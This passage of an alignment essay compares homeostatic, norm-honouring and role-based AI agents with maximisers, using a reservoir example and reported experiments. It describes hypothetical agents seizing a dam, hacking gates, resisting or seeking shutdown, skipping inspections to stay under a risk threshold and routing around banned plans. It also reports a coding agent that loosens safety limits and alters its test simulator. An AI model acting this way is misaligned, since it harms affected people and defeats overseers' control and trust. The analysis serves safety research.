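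Suppose an agent looks after two water tanks of equal weight, both 10 units below target, and has 10 units of water to share between them.

| Water delivered | Shortfalls left | Penalty if errors simply add up | Penalty if errors are squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 | 68 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 50 |

If the errors are added, the agent has no reason to prefer one split to another. If they are squared first, the agent does best with an even split, because the first unit it gives to a tank 10 units short cuts the penalty by 19 (from 100 to 81), while the last unit needed to fill it cuts the penalty by only 1. Even if the first tank counts nine times as much as the second, the best split still leaves the first tank 1 unit short and the second 9.

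The same arithmetic can lead the agent to move a variable off its target. Suppose the reservoir is 10 points below its setpoint and relations with the upstream town are exactly at theirs, which gives a penalty of 100. By taking some of the town's water, the agent could leave both variables 6 points off and reduce the penalty to 72, so it would take the water. The designer also has to decide how much ill feeling equals 6 points of water, and the formula doesn't specify this.

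### Which safety claims follow from the formula

Pihlakas makes three main claims for homeostatic agents: they rest once their variables are on target, they have less reason to go to extremes because less is at stake in any one objective, and they are easier to interrupt or correct.

The claim about rest is true of an agent that considers only the present moment, since no action can improve on a reward of zero. But an agent that looks ahead has to allow for chance. For any variable that fluctuates,

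expected squared error = (average error)² + variance

where the variance measures how widely the variable spreads around its average. If tomorrow's water level will average exactly 70 per cent but typically varies by 2 points either way, the expected penalty is 4. A spare pump that halves the variation cuts the penalty to 1, and control of the upstream dam might cut it further. The agent therefore has something to gain from both even when today's level is perfect.

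These gains soon become small. Halving the variation again, from 1 point to half a point, saves only 0.75. Pihlakas expects the agent to turn to its other objectives at that stage, and even a modest cost for each action would make it stop. (One critic objected that a "lazy" agent could build a tireless helper to carry on for it.)

The formula supports the claim about lower stakes only for gains. An agent can never gain more than the penalty it currently expects, but that penalty has no limit, and squaring makes it grow fast. A 10 per cent chance of a flood that takes the level 40 points above target has an expected penalty of 160. To avoid that risk, the agent would accept certain damage of 12 points to its relations with the town, a penalty of 144. It therefore has little reason to do anything drastic in a quiet year but a strong reason in an emergency. The designer could cap the penalty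 for each variable, but then the agent would have no reason to limit further damage once that variable's penalty had reached the cap.

The formula doesn't by itself make a homeostatic agent easier to interrupt. Like the reservoir agent that the council wanted to replace, a homeostatic agent may have a reason to resist or seek being switched off, depending on what its score counts afterwards. A standard about respecting people's requests would have to stay outside the sum, because the agent could trade it off against the other terms if it were one of the squared terms.

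All this leaves out useful work. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving an agent an ordinary task reward and subtracting a homeostatic cost, which may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone can't ensure that. If the reservoir agent earned 4 points for each percentage point of water it stored, and lost points equal to the square of its distance from 70 per cent, it would score highest at 72 per cent. If it earned 40 points for each percentage point, it would score highest at 90 per cent. Keramati and Gutkin found the same kind of shift when they modelled overeating. Simulated animals with ordinary food settled at their setpoint, but they settled above it when tasty food brought a bonus unrelated to need. *Interoceptive machine framework* also lets internal variables act directly on the agent's choices, which would work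 better if a dangerous reading could block an action outright.

### Learning agents in small grid worlds

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024; revised November 2025) presents eight main environments for testing agents on such aims, plus a simple one that only checks whether an agent can collect food. In each, the agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. Two environments contain hazards. Another requires the agent to keep its food level within a range, and three more add water, then gold, then silver. In the sustainability environment, food grows back more slowly when little is left, and never returns if the agent eats it all. In the last, two agents share one food tile and earn points for letting each other eat.

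Pihlakas tried three standard learning algorithms, called DQN, PPO and A2C, with three network designs each. Every learner trained for about a million steps. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had one practice episode and one test. For comparison, Pihlakas included an agent that moved at random and another that followed handwritten rules. These are average scores on layouts that changed between training and testing, with the best network design for each algorithm:

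| Environment | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.3 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −184.5 | −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Sustainability | 9.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Share food | −87.5 | −81.8 | −88.9 | −89.0 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

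DQN and GPT-4o mini collected unlimited food almost perfectly but did no better than chance at keeping a food level within a range. Handwritten rules that worked much like a feedback regulator managed this, so the task was feasible. Keeping the layout fixed so that agents could memorise it helped only a little, and the best learner still scored −72.9. Pihlakas had included no rules about sustainability, and on the sustainability test the random agent did best because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread.

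These averages don't show whether the learners had turned into maximisers of food, because they combine the penalties for eating too much and too little. An agent that had learned nothing would score about the same. The low scores also come from general-purpose algorithms given a fixed amount of training, and other researchers have trained homeostatic agents successfully. Yoshida and colleagues report that the method has worked on a real robot.

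One difficulty for homeostatic agents is that their needs compete. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes a map on which each resource has its own location, so an agent that stays to replenish one internal level lets the others run down. Yoshida and colleagues describe related work by Zack Dulberg's team, which gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next move. These agents performed better in complex environments than agents with a single learner.

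Good average results can hide serious failures. Pihlakas mentions DQN experiments in which the agent did well in 95 per cent of trials and badly in the other 5 per cent. The suite doesn't yet test the claim about interruption; Pihlakas lists corrigibility as a theme for future environments.

### Language models with two setpoints

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave the problem to language models as plain text. They tested GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in sets of ten 100-step runs. At each step, the model read the current level of an internal variable and replied with a number of units to consume. The variable had a target of 100, with no penalty within a small range around it. It also rose or fell at random by a few units each step, so the model sometimes had to wait for an excess to pass.

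Both models mostly kept a single variable close to its target. When given two independent variables, they often drove one far above its target, usually after a period of sensible choices. The worst case that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print is a GPT-4o mini run that ended with variable B 10,978 units above its target. Variable A stayed within a few units of its own target in the steps they show.

| Step | A's distance from target before the choice | Units chosen for A | Units chosen for B | B's distance from target afterwards |
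|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | +5 | 0 | 75 | +871 |
| 45 | +1 | 0 | 80 | +955 |
| 46 | −2 | 5 | 0 | +948 |
| 47 | +5 | 0 | 85 | +1,038 |
| 98 | +6 | 0 | 320 | +10,657 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 325 | +10,984 |
| 100 | −6 | 6 | 0 | +10,978 |

The model still responded to A's level. When A fell below its target, the model raised it, and at step 100 it chose exactly the right amount. When A needed nothing, the model raised B, although the correct action was to consume nothing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may have difficulty doing nothing, but the same models did nothing when appropriate if they had only one variable to maintain.

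We can't tell from these runs how common the failure is, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose examples to illustrate types of failure and report no overall rates. Some runs finished with no obvious runaway. The printed example of Claude 3.5 Haiku with two setpoints is much milder. The model used only the numbers 0 and 7 and let B climb to 15 above its target. Both models date from 2024, and there seem to be no published reruns on newer ones, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

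### Imitation, maximising and other explanations

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's leading explanation is that the models copied themselves. A language model predicts what text comes next, and after many steps much of the text it is given is its own earlier choices. It may continue that pattern and lose track of the instructions. A sequence such as 315, 320, 325 is easy to continue. In the sustainability task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and then 4 units, though nothing in the task required this pattern. But the models did well in runs with one variable, which also fill up with earlier choices. The abstract of a 2026 revision of *BioBlue* keeps imitation as its hypothesis but doesn't explain why the models did better with one variable.

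*BioBlue* also suggests that a model under uncertainty defaults to maximising. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models to "optimise for the best rewards", but the one-variable prompt used the same words. The explanation fits GPT-4o mini's handling of variable B better than the rest of its behaviour, since it held A steady and harvested too little in the sustainability task. Even with B, it wasn't maximising the reward, which fell with every surplus unit. A model that successfully maximised Pihlakas's formula would have stopped feeding B near 100. *BioBlue* therefore shows a language model failing to pursue a homeostatic aim, but it doesn't show that the aim itself leads a capable agent to maximise without limit.

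Training that adds several rewards together could have taught the models to neglect one of them. If a unit of one good is always worth as much as a unit of another, an agent loses nothing by collecting only one of the goods. This would explain their behaviour in a separate task, in which they divided ten units a step between two stockpiles and each extra unit in a stockpile was worth less than the last. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one run with 1,076 units in one stockpile and 154 in the other, when it could have had 615 in each. Telling the models that balance would earn more reward improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still ended one run with 125 and 1,105. Training on added rewards is a poorer explanation of what happened to variable B, where the extra units brought a penalty however the model added them up.

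Long repetition might also disturb a model's internal state, a little like boredom or fatigue in people, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose urge caution about this comparison. One GPT-4o mini run fits this explanation because it went wrong only at about step 42. But the run that ended at 10,978 had started to overfeed B by step 8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had abandoned its second stockpile by step 11.

A simple experiment could separate imitation from the other possible causes by showing the models only the current levels, which contained everything relevant to the next choice. If the models still ran away without seeing their past choices, imitation could not be the cause.

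### When a setpoint belongs to someone else

The variables in these experiments describe the agent's own condition. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked what would make a homeostatic agent look after another. They borrowed the set-up from research on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. In their simplest simulation, one agent can eat food or pass it to a partner that can do nothing for itself. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it gets food. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

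An agent that cared only about its own energy rarely shared. Letting it see the partner's energy level made no difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

A selfish agent would let its partner fail, even though that ended the run for both, because its reward came from reducing drive and an agent that has already eaten can't gain anything overall from more time. In this respect, the experiment supports the view that a homeostatic agent needn't value its own continuation. It also shows that such indifference can harm others who depend on the agent.

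The effect carried over to a row of five squares, where the agent had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a partner at the other. In one version, it had to infer the partner's energy from an outward "expression", which it learned to read by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. Agents that only observed the partner kept both alive for about 350 steps on average. Agents with the shared drive kept both alive for about 2,150, and those that could also use the partner's state to choose their actions did so for up to about 2,800. All of them learned with PPO, one of the algorithms that did badly in Pihlakas's grid worlds. In a third simulation, where both agents could move freely, an agent with the shared drive fetched food for a partner that had too little energy to move.

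Coupling is still a weighted sum, so the weight of 0.5 determines how much of its own need the agent will give up for its partner's. The agent also responds to its estimate of the partner's state, which it could learn to manipulate. In these simulations, it could change its partner's expression only by feeding the partner or letting it go hungry. A more capable agent might find it easier to persuade a hungry person to say they were fine. This would lower the agent's estimate of their need, and therefore its own drive, while the person stayed hungry.

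## Keeping a norm and promoting a norm

Yoshida and Man's agent fed its partner because half of the partner's need counted in its own score. When a norm is one term in a score, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. A norm can also limit what the agent itself may do. How much such a limit restrains the agent depends on whose conduct it covers and when.

### Honouring and promoting

In *Consequentialism* (1991), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes honouring a value from promoting it. Someone honours a norm by keeping to it in their own conduct now, and promotes it by acting so that people keep to it as much as possible, whoever they are and whenever they act.

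*Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (Pettit, 2000) describes two pacifists. One refuses to fight even if refusing leads to more violence overall. The other would fight a war if it prevented enough later wars. The two often agree in practice. The Quakers and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but Russell supported the Second.

Suppose five smaller towns on the reservoir's river also owe their farmers water on Friday, and all five are short of it. They can keep their agreements only if the reservoir agent breaks its own and pumps Friday's release to them. A promoter sends them the water, because one breach is fewer than five. An honourer releases the water to its own farmers, though it may ask them to give up this week's share, since the people an agreement protects can waive it.

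The promoter also has a reason to want control of other towns' gates. Suppose 40 towns would break their agreements 100 times next year, and an agent that ran all their gates could cut this to 10. Even if the agent had to break into each town's system and each break-in counted as a breach, the total would fall to 50 in the first year and to 10 after that. The promoter would therefore want to run every gate, and survival and resources would help it do so. The honourer has no such reason, because other towns' breaches don't count against it and breaking into their systems would itself be a breach.

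The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He used "utilitarianism of rights" for the view that people should minimise the total number of rights violations. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) illustrates this view with someone who can stop a killer from murdering two innocent people only by killing one innocent person. Under the utilitarianism of rights, they should do so. Nozick instead thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do even when a violation would prevent more violations.

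Nozick's reason for side constraints was that people are separate. A person may accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, but society is not a larger person who gains when one member suffers for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* replies that a utilitarian needn't believe in such a person, and can hold that it is rational to keep losses low, whoever bears them. An engineer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because side constraints remove an agent's reason to police others, which is desirable in a machine even if promoting norms turns out to be the better morality for people.

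Nozick's basic rights are all negative, so anyone can respect them by doing nothing. The weekly water release is a positive duty, and the agent needs water, working gates and electricity to perform it. An agent that honours positive duties therefore has some use for resources, and it also needs negative norms to limit how it gets them.

Honouring also has a moral drawback. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends norms that let people with different values live together without interfering in one another's affairs, but accepts that stopping child abuse or genocide can justify interfering. An agent that strictly honoured these norms would not interfere even then. This matters little for a machine that runs a reservoir and can call the police, but it would matter more for one that commanded soldiers.

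Pettit doubts that honouring is stable as a moral view. Someone who thinks it right to keep an agreement should think it right for anyone in the same position. That seems to give them a reason to prefer that everyone keep agreements, and breaking one is sometimes the best way to satisfy that preference. Pettit concludes that honourers must treat "right" somewhat like "prudent", so that an act's being right for one person gives that person a reason to do it but gives others no reason to want it done. He thinks this is a serious drawback, though perhaps not serious enough to rule the view out. The danger for a machine is practical, because an agent that reasons from "I should keep this agreement" to "agreements should be kept" has begun to move from honouring to promoting.

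### One breach now against five later

Now suppose that the agent itself would commit all five later breaches. The gate to the farmers' channel is wearing out. A mechanic can repair it only this Friday, and the gate must stay shut during the repair. If the agent makes Friday's release, the gate will jam in the autumn and the agent will miss five releases.

An agent that aims to commit as few breaches as possible over its lifetime shuts the gate. Most people would do the same after talking to the farmers. But this agent is promoting its own good record, which gives it reasons to act long before any breach. If the upstream dam might one day cause it to miss a release, it has a reason to take control of the dam. It also has a reason to persuade the council to make no new agreements, since it can't break an agreement that doesn't exist. It might even try to get itself switched off so that it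 can't commit any more breaches.

In a footnote, Pettit mentions a stricter kind of honouring, in which the agent must keep the norm at each moment, even if that means keeping it less often over its life. Only this version removes the agent's reason to manage its own future.

| What the agent tries to avoid | One breach now prevents five by others | One breach now prevents five of its own | What the norm gives it reason to control |
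|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches by anyone, at any time | Breaks the agreement | Breaks the agreement | Everyone who might commit a breach |
| Its own breaches, at any time | Keeps it | Breaks it | Anything that might cause it to commit a breach later |
| A breach in its present act | Keeps it | Keeps it | Nothing beyond the present act |

A norm about the present act also avoids a puzzle about copies. If a thousand copies of the agent each run a reservoir, a norm against "my breaches" might cover breaches by any of them, giving each copy a reason to police the rest.

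Under the strict version, the agent can let the water run low on Monday without breaching anything, because no release is due that day, but by Friday there may be no water left to release. The designer therefore has to add a norm of present care, such as taking the usual steps each day to keep Friday's release possible. The norm has to be limited to usual steps, because a norm of doing everything possible to protect Friday's release would soon lead the agent to the upstream dam. In the case of the worn gate, the duty to repair it and the duty to release the water conflict on the same day, and the agent should take the conflict to the council.

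### Writing a norm as a utility function

Critics can reply that an honourer is just a maximiser with an unusual utility function. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and philosophers call restating other moral theories in its terms "consequentialising". James Dreier's method, which Brown quotes, is to take the features of an action that a theory counts as relevant and build them "into the consequences". If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this works for any plausible theory.

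The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If everyone shares one ranking of outcomes, one broken promise is better than two, so Abe should break his. To get the opposite verdict, the consequentialiser gives Abe a personal ranking in which his own broken promise is worse than the other two together. The ranking may also have to depend on the time, and Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the project as letting value vary with both the agent and the time.

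For the reservoir agent, such a function is easy to write:

score this Friday = −1 if the agent breaks its agreement today, and 0 if it does not

An agent that maximises this score keeps the agreement in both of the cases above.

Brown shows that consequentialising has limits if it must produce a single ranking for everybody. Such a ranking cannot capture side constraints, because they give different people different aims. It cannot capture absolute prohibitions that can conflict, because they may forbid every option, whereas a ranking of finitely many options always has a best one. It also cannot capture some forms of satisficing. Suppose an option is acceptable if it yields at least 80 per cent as much welfare as the best one available. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the one worth 100 is acceptable and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 60, the ones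 worth 100 and 80 are both acceptable. No fixed ranking can place 100 above 80 in the first case and level with it in the second.

An engineer can get around the first limit by writing a separate function for each agent and each Friday. The second limit matters more because, when two absolute norms conflict, a maximiser chooses whichever breach scores better, while an agent that works from the norms themselves can recognise that it has no permitted option and ask what to do.

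Even if the critics can write the norm as a utility function, the convergence argument does not apply to the function above. Nothing that happens after Friday affects the score, so survival, money and the upstream dam are useless for raising it. The convergence argument assumes an agent that cares about future outcomes, and rewriting a norm as a utility function doesn't make the agent care about them.

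However, other functions fit the same conduct. Suppose an agent adds up its breaches over all future Fridays, but gives each week's breach a tenth of the weight of the previous week's. A breach today counts as 1, and breaches on every later Friday together count as only about 0.11, so this agent also keeps its agreement in both cases. Someone who watched the two agents only on Fridays could not tell them apart. But on Monday, when no release is due, the second agent can improve its expected score by seizing the dam, and it will unless the score counts the seizure as a breach too.

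It matters whether an agent plans with a utility function or only behaves in a way that one describes. Brown makes a similar distinction between a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which is how someone chooses. A person who wants to fall asleep does better not to aim at it directly. A program might check each proposed action against a list of norms and discard the actions that fail. An observer could write down a utility function that describes the program's choices, even though no part of the program uses one. But a planner that uses that function to search ten years ahead may find ways to raise its score that the observer never thought of.

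### How much risk of a breach is too much?

The examples so far involve an agent that knows for certain whether an act would breach a norm, but usually it would have only an estimate. A rule against every act that might lead to a breach would forbid almost everything, even a routine test of the gate, since the test could jam it before Friday.

One reason to consequentialise is that utility functions handle risk more smoothly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who consequentialises only to apply a non-consequentialist theory when information is incomplete. But both infinite and finite penalties for a breach cause problems. If a breach is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-million chance of it is as bad in expectation as a certainty, so the agent can't prefer the safer act. If a breach loses 1,000 points, the agent will accept a 1 per cent risk of it for any gain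 above 10 points, and will commit the breach outright for a gain above 1,000.

A designer could instead set a threshold and permit any act with less than, say, a 1 per cent chance of causing a breach. Small risks then add up over many acts, as they do for a quantiliser. The threshold also gives an agent that wants to act a reason to avoid learning more about the risk. If it estimates the risk at 0.9 per cent, it might skip inspecting the gate, because the inspection might raise the estimate above 1 per cent and rule the act out.

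Applying the threshold to a whole year would stop the risks from adding up unnoticed, but it would give the agent a risk budget to manage. If the limit is 5 per cent and the upstream dam accounts for 4, controlling the dam would free most of the budget. The council could keep the running total itself and tell the agent when to stop taking risks. The council would also have to specify what the agent should do in a drought, when every option, including doing nothing, might exceed the limit.

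Nozick faced the same difficulty with people. One chapter of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* concerns acts that risk violating rights but don't themselves violate them. According to Reason's review of the book, he partially develops a theory there.

### Searching around the rules

A side constraint removes some plans from a maximiser's list and leaves it to pick the best of the rest. Suppose the council forbids the reservoir agent to break into the upstream dam's controls. The agent considers these plans for keeping the water level in its band:

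| Plan | Chance of a year without leaving the band | Forbidden by the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the dam's controls | 69% | Yes |
| Pay a contractor to break in | 68% | No |
| Buy the firm that maintains the dam's software | 65% | No |
| Negotiate with the upstream town | 50% | No |

The agent pays the contractor. If the council forbids that too, the agent buys the firm. It negotiates only after a third rule forbids the purchase, and a more capable planner would have found more plans to try before negotiating.

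*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the same problem in a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent's score depends on how few outages occur and whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers who spotted either trick could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

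One remedy is to ban a result, such as gaining control of the dam by any route. This covers the contractor and the purchase, but the agent then has to judge what counts as control, and a maximiser would prefer a narrow reading. Another is to list the permitted actions and forbid everything else, which is safer but leaves the agent unable to respond when something unexpected happens. When a rule doesn't clearly cover a case, people usually consider what the rule is for, which they learn from the relationships and practices it belongs to.

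How an agent chooses a plan matters as much as how its norms are worded. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan tends to exploit any gap in its rules that raises the score. This is much less likely if the planner considers ordinary plans first and stops at the first one that is good enough, provided that an ordinary plan can be good enough.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

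Marklund and colleagues also prove a general result about "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes. They contrast these with "deontological" objectives, which score the agent's actions directly, as when engineers train a system to imitate what people do. A maintenance aim that scores the water level is consequentialist, even if it sounds modest.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer's preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent receives a simplified version, fixed in advance. The agent knows its surroundings and maximises the simplified objective. They compare the result with two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without knowing its surroundings or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot like this would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is a highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective, which might rearrange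 the world beyond recognition. They define a catastrophe as an average result below some threshold between the two baselines.

To stay above the threshold, the simplified objective must carry a minimum amount of information about the designer's real preferences:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, where each outcome's chance is averaged over the surroundings the agent might face. D is the gap between the threshold and the second baseline. The designer has to convey many safe outcomes to the agent because any particular one is probably out of reach.

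Suppose outcomes range in value from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the second baseline, with an allowance for its variation, is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures in practice. For their coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

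These estimates depend on the strong assumption, which the paper acknowledges, that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Learning that it is bad to flood one farm would not help the agent judge whether to flood the next. The paper also proves a version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argues that this may not reduce the burden much. But human preferences have more structure than that. An agent that understood why flooding a farm is bad could apply the same reason to roads, houses and schools. The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps consulting the council and revises its objective as it learns.

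Marklund and colleagues show that limiting an agent's capabilities can help. If the agent stays close enough to the harmless baseline, even a poor objective can make it more useful than that baseline, as long as some harmless policies are better than others. Taylor's quantiliser uses a similar idea when it stays close to what human operators do.

They bring in objectives that score actions only as a contrast, and don't prove that such objectives are safe. In their view, the great promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, and this relies on objectives that score outcomes. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing the cure, but can't score each step towards a cure that nobody has found. An agent scored only on its actions loses more usefulness in some jobs than in others. People already know how to run a reservoir, so an agent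 that follows their practice loses little. An agent that does medical research would lose much more. If engineers instead let it search freely for results within a set of rules, it could also search for gaps in the rules.

### Would a rule-following AI be safe?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI could follow a respectable moral theory and still endanger people if the theory recommends something terrible. Deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, looks promising for AI because many versions contain strong rules against harming people. But D'Alessandro treats moral behaviour and safety as separate properties. For example, an abusive chatbot is safe but not moral if only a few thick-skinned researchers can talk to it.

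Confidence in such an AI also depends on whether the rules are correct, whether training instils them, whether the AI applies them properly in each case, and whether it approximates them well when it can't. If each of these four conditions had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only about 66 per cent. D'Alessandro therefore recommends putting safety ahead of the rules when they conflict and the possible harm is extreme, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not human extinction.

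In a comment on an earlier draft, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI would be prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering", and added that more than the wording of the rules determines how such an agent acts. The paper is less about loopholes than about rules that an AI follows sincerely. It looks for dangers in several standard forms of deontology, including moderate ones that treat causing harm as worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. Because every life contains some harm, an AI with that view might be drawn to antinatalism, the position that bringing new people into existence is wrong.

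How dangerous this would be depends on whether the AI honours the rule or promotes it. An AI that only honoured antinatalism might refuse to help run a fertility clinic, which would be a nuisance. It would have a reason to stop people from having children only if it promoted the rule or also had a duty to protect people from harm by others. Many versions of deontology include such a duty, so an engineer who wants an agent that only honours norms can't simply copy one of them.

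## Acting from relationships, roles and practices

Most people decide how to act without a fixed list of norms or a moral theory. They learn what they owe a neighbour by knowing that neighbour, and what a water engineer does in a drought by working with water engineers. Some researchers think AI agents could take guidance from the same sources.

### A friend and a collector of friendships

Ben has been offered a job abroad and asks his friend Ana whether to take it. Ana thinks about whether the job would suit him. If she instead wanted the friendship to last as long as possible, and expected it to last thirty years if he stayed and five if he left, she would talk him out of going. If she wanted as many friends as possible, she would cut the conversation short and go out to meet new people.

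She still looks after the friendship. If Ben moves away, she will phone him and save up for a visit. But her reasons are about Ben and their history, not about how much friendship there will be in total. He will be lonely in a new city, and he came to see her when she was ill.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that what is right between friends depends on their exact history. They draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorted relationships into a few basic forms. Close families often share things without keeping accounts, while friends in a pub take turns to buy the drinks, so tonight's buyer depends on who paid last time. A homeostatic agent could manage the drinks by keeping the number of rounds owed at a setpoint of zero, but the same approach would go wrong at a family dinner,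 where keeping accounts is itself a mistake.

If the reservoir agent maximised its years of good relations with the farmers downstream, it might hide a leak from them or tie them to a fifty-year contract with a heavy penalty for leaving. An agent that acted from the relationship would warn them in July that water might be short in August. It would also let them end the agreement if they decided to drill their own wells.

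This describes the conduct an engineer wants, but it doesn't explain how a machine would work out what a relationship calls for.

### Aligning a system to its role

AI developers often try to make a system do what people prefer, and they infer those preferences from people's choices. A common model is

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × its expected utility)

where β measures how reliably someone picks what is better by their own lights. Say a councillor votes for a large water release three times out of four and a small one otherwise. With β set to 1, the model infers that the large release is worth more to the councillor by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. But if we reverse the signs of both β and the utilities, every probability stays the same. The votes fit equally well with a councillor who hates large releases and usually votes for the wrong thing.

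Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that even a bias towards simpler models can't rule out such interpretations. They also have a deeper objection, which is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The results change over time and conflict between settings, so an agent that aims to satisfy preferences has no stable target. (It might also find it easier to change what people want than to supply it.)

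One proposal is to align each AI system to the norms of its social role. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Under this proposal, everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on the standards. Learning a reward from people's choices would still suit narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

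A reservoir keeper measures the water, makes forecasts, arranges repairs and reports honestly. If residents want full swimming pools in August and farmers want the water for their crops, the keeper doesn't have to add up these preferences, because the council decides between them. The role also limits what the agent has to care about. It would have views about how to operate the gates, but not about who should govern the town upstream. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent doesn't need one utility function covering everything, and that engineers can build tools whose preferences are consistent only locally.

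However, a role restrains an agent only as much as its norms do. A police officer's role includes stopping other people from breaking the law, and a fund manager's is largely to maximise returns within it. The role of general assistant has hardly any limits, since almost any act can help somebody. Human roles also developed for people who do one job at a time and work limited hours. Nobody has ever assisted a million people at once, so there is no established standard for doing it well.

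In a 2025 paper on relational norms for human-AI cooperation, Brian Earp and colleagues argue that the norms for an AI tutor or companion should depend on its relationship with the user. They also argue that some human norms do not apply to an AI, because it lacks some human needs and capacities.

### Asking what someone like me does here

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would come to share one ethics. In their view, societies hold together because conventions, norms and institutions manage conflicts that never go away. For example, members of a parliament who share few values can still pass laws if they follow its procedures.

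An AI that joins such a society has to adapt its behavior to each setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI that helps comedians write but unacceptable from one that answers calls about broken printers, even if the same model runs both.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) turns the account into a theory of how people choose. It contrasts two sequences of questions that someone might work through, the second from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen.

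| Step | Choosing by consequences | Choosing by appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What could I do? | What sort of situation is this? |
| 2 | What would each option lead to? | What sort of person am I? |
| 3 | Which is worth most on average? | What do people like me do in situations like this? |

Leibo and colleagues explain where the answers come from by modeling people as if each had a language model in their brain that continues patterns. Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she likes apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have a stronger effect and would come back to her whenever she saw one. If there were a plate instead of the banana, she wouldn't need a rule against eating it, because everything she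 has learned already makes that very unlikely. She doesn't have to rank outcomes by their value in any of these cases.

An agent of this kind learns norms in two ways. It can store an explicit rule in memory and recall it when it applies. Or, after enough repetition, the pattern becomes part of the network itself, much as people learn to stand at the right distance from a stranger without being able to say what that distance is. Explicit rules are easier to argue away. Few people reason themselves out of keeping the right distance, but someone who feels obliged to give to charity may think of richer people who give nothing and decide they no longer have to.

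Signs of approval and disapproval, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctions, are the main evidence about norms. In their account, conduct is a norm when a widespread convention of sanctioning supports it. People also learn from sanctions aimed at someone else. If Ana complains to Ben about something the prime minister did, Ben learns what people expect of prime ministers, even though the prime minister never hears the complaint. A reservoir agent could learn the same way by attending a council meeting where a councillor scolds an engineer for opening a gate without telling the farmers.

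Choosing actions by asking what people in a given role do could discourage an agent from seeking power, because few precedents involve it. For a reservoir keeper in a dry August, most precedents are hosepipe bans and phone calls to the town upstream, and hardly any are break-ins. In this respect, the agent resembles a quantiliser that draws on what human operators have done.

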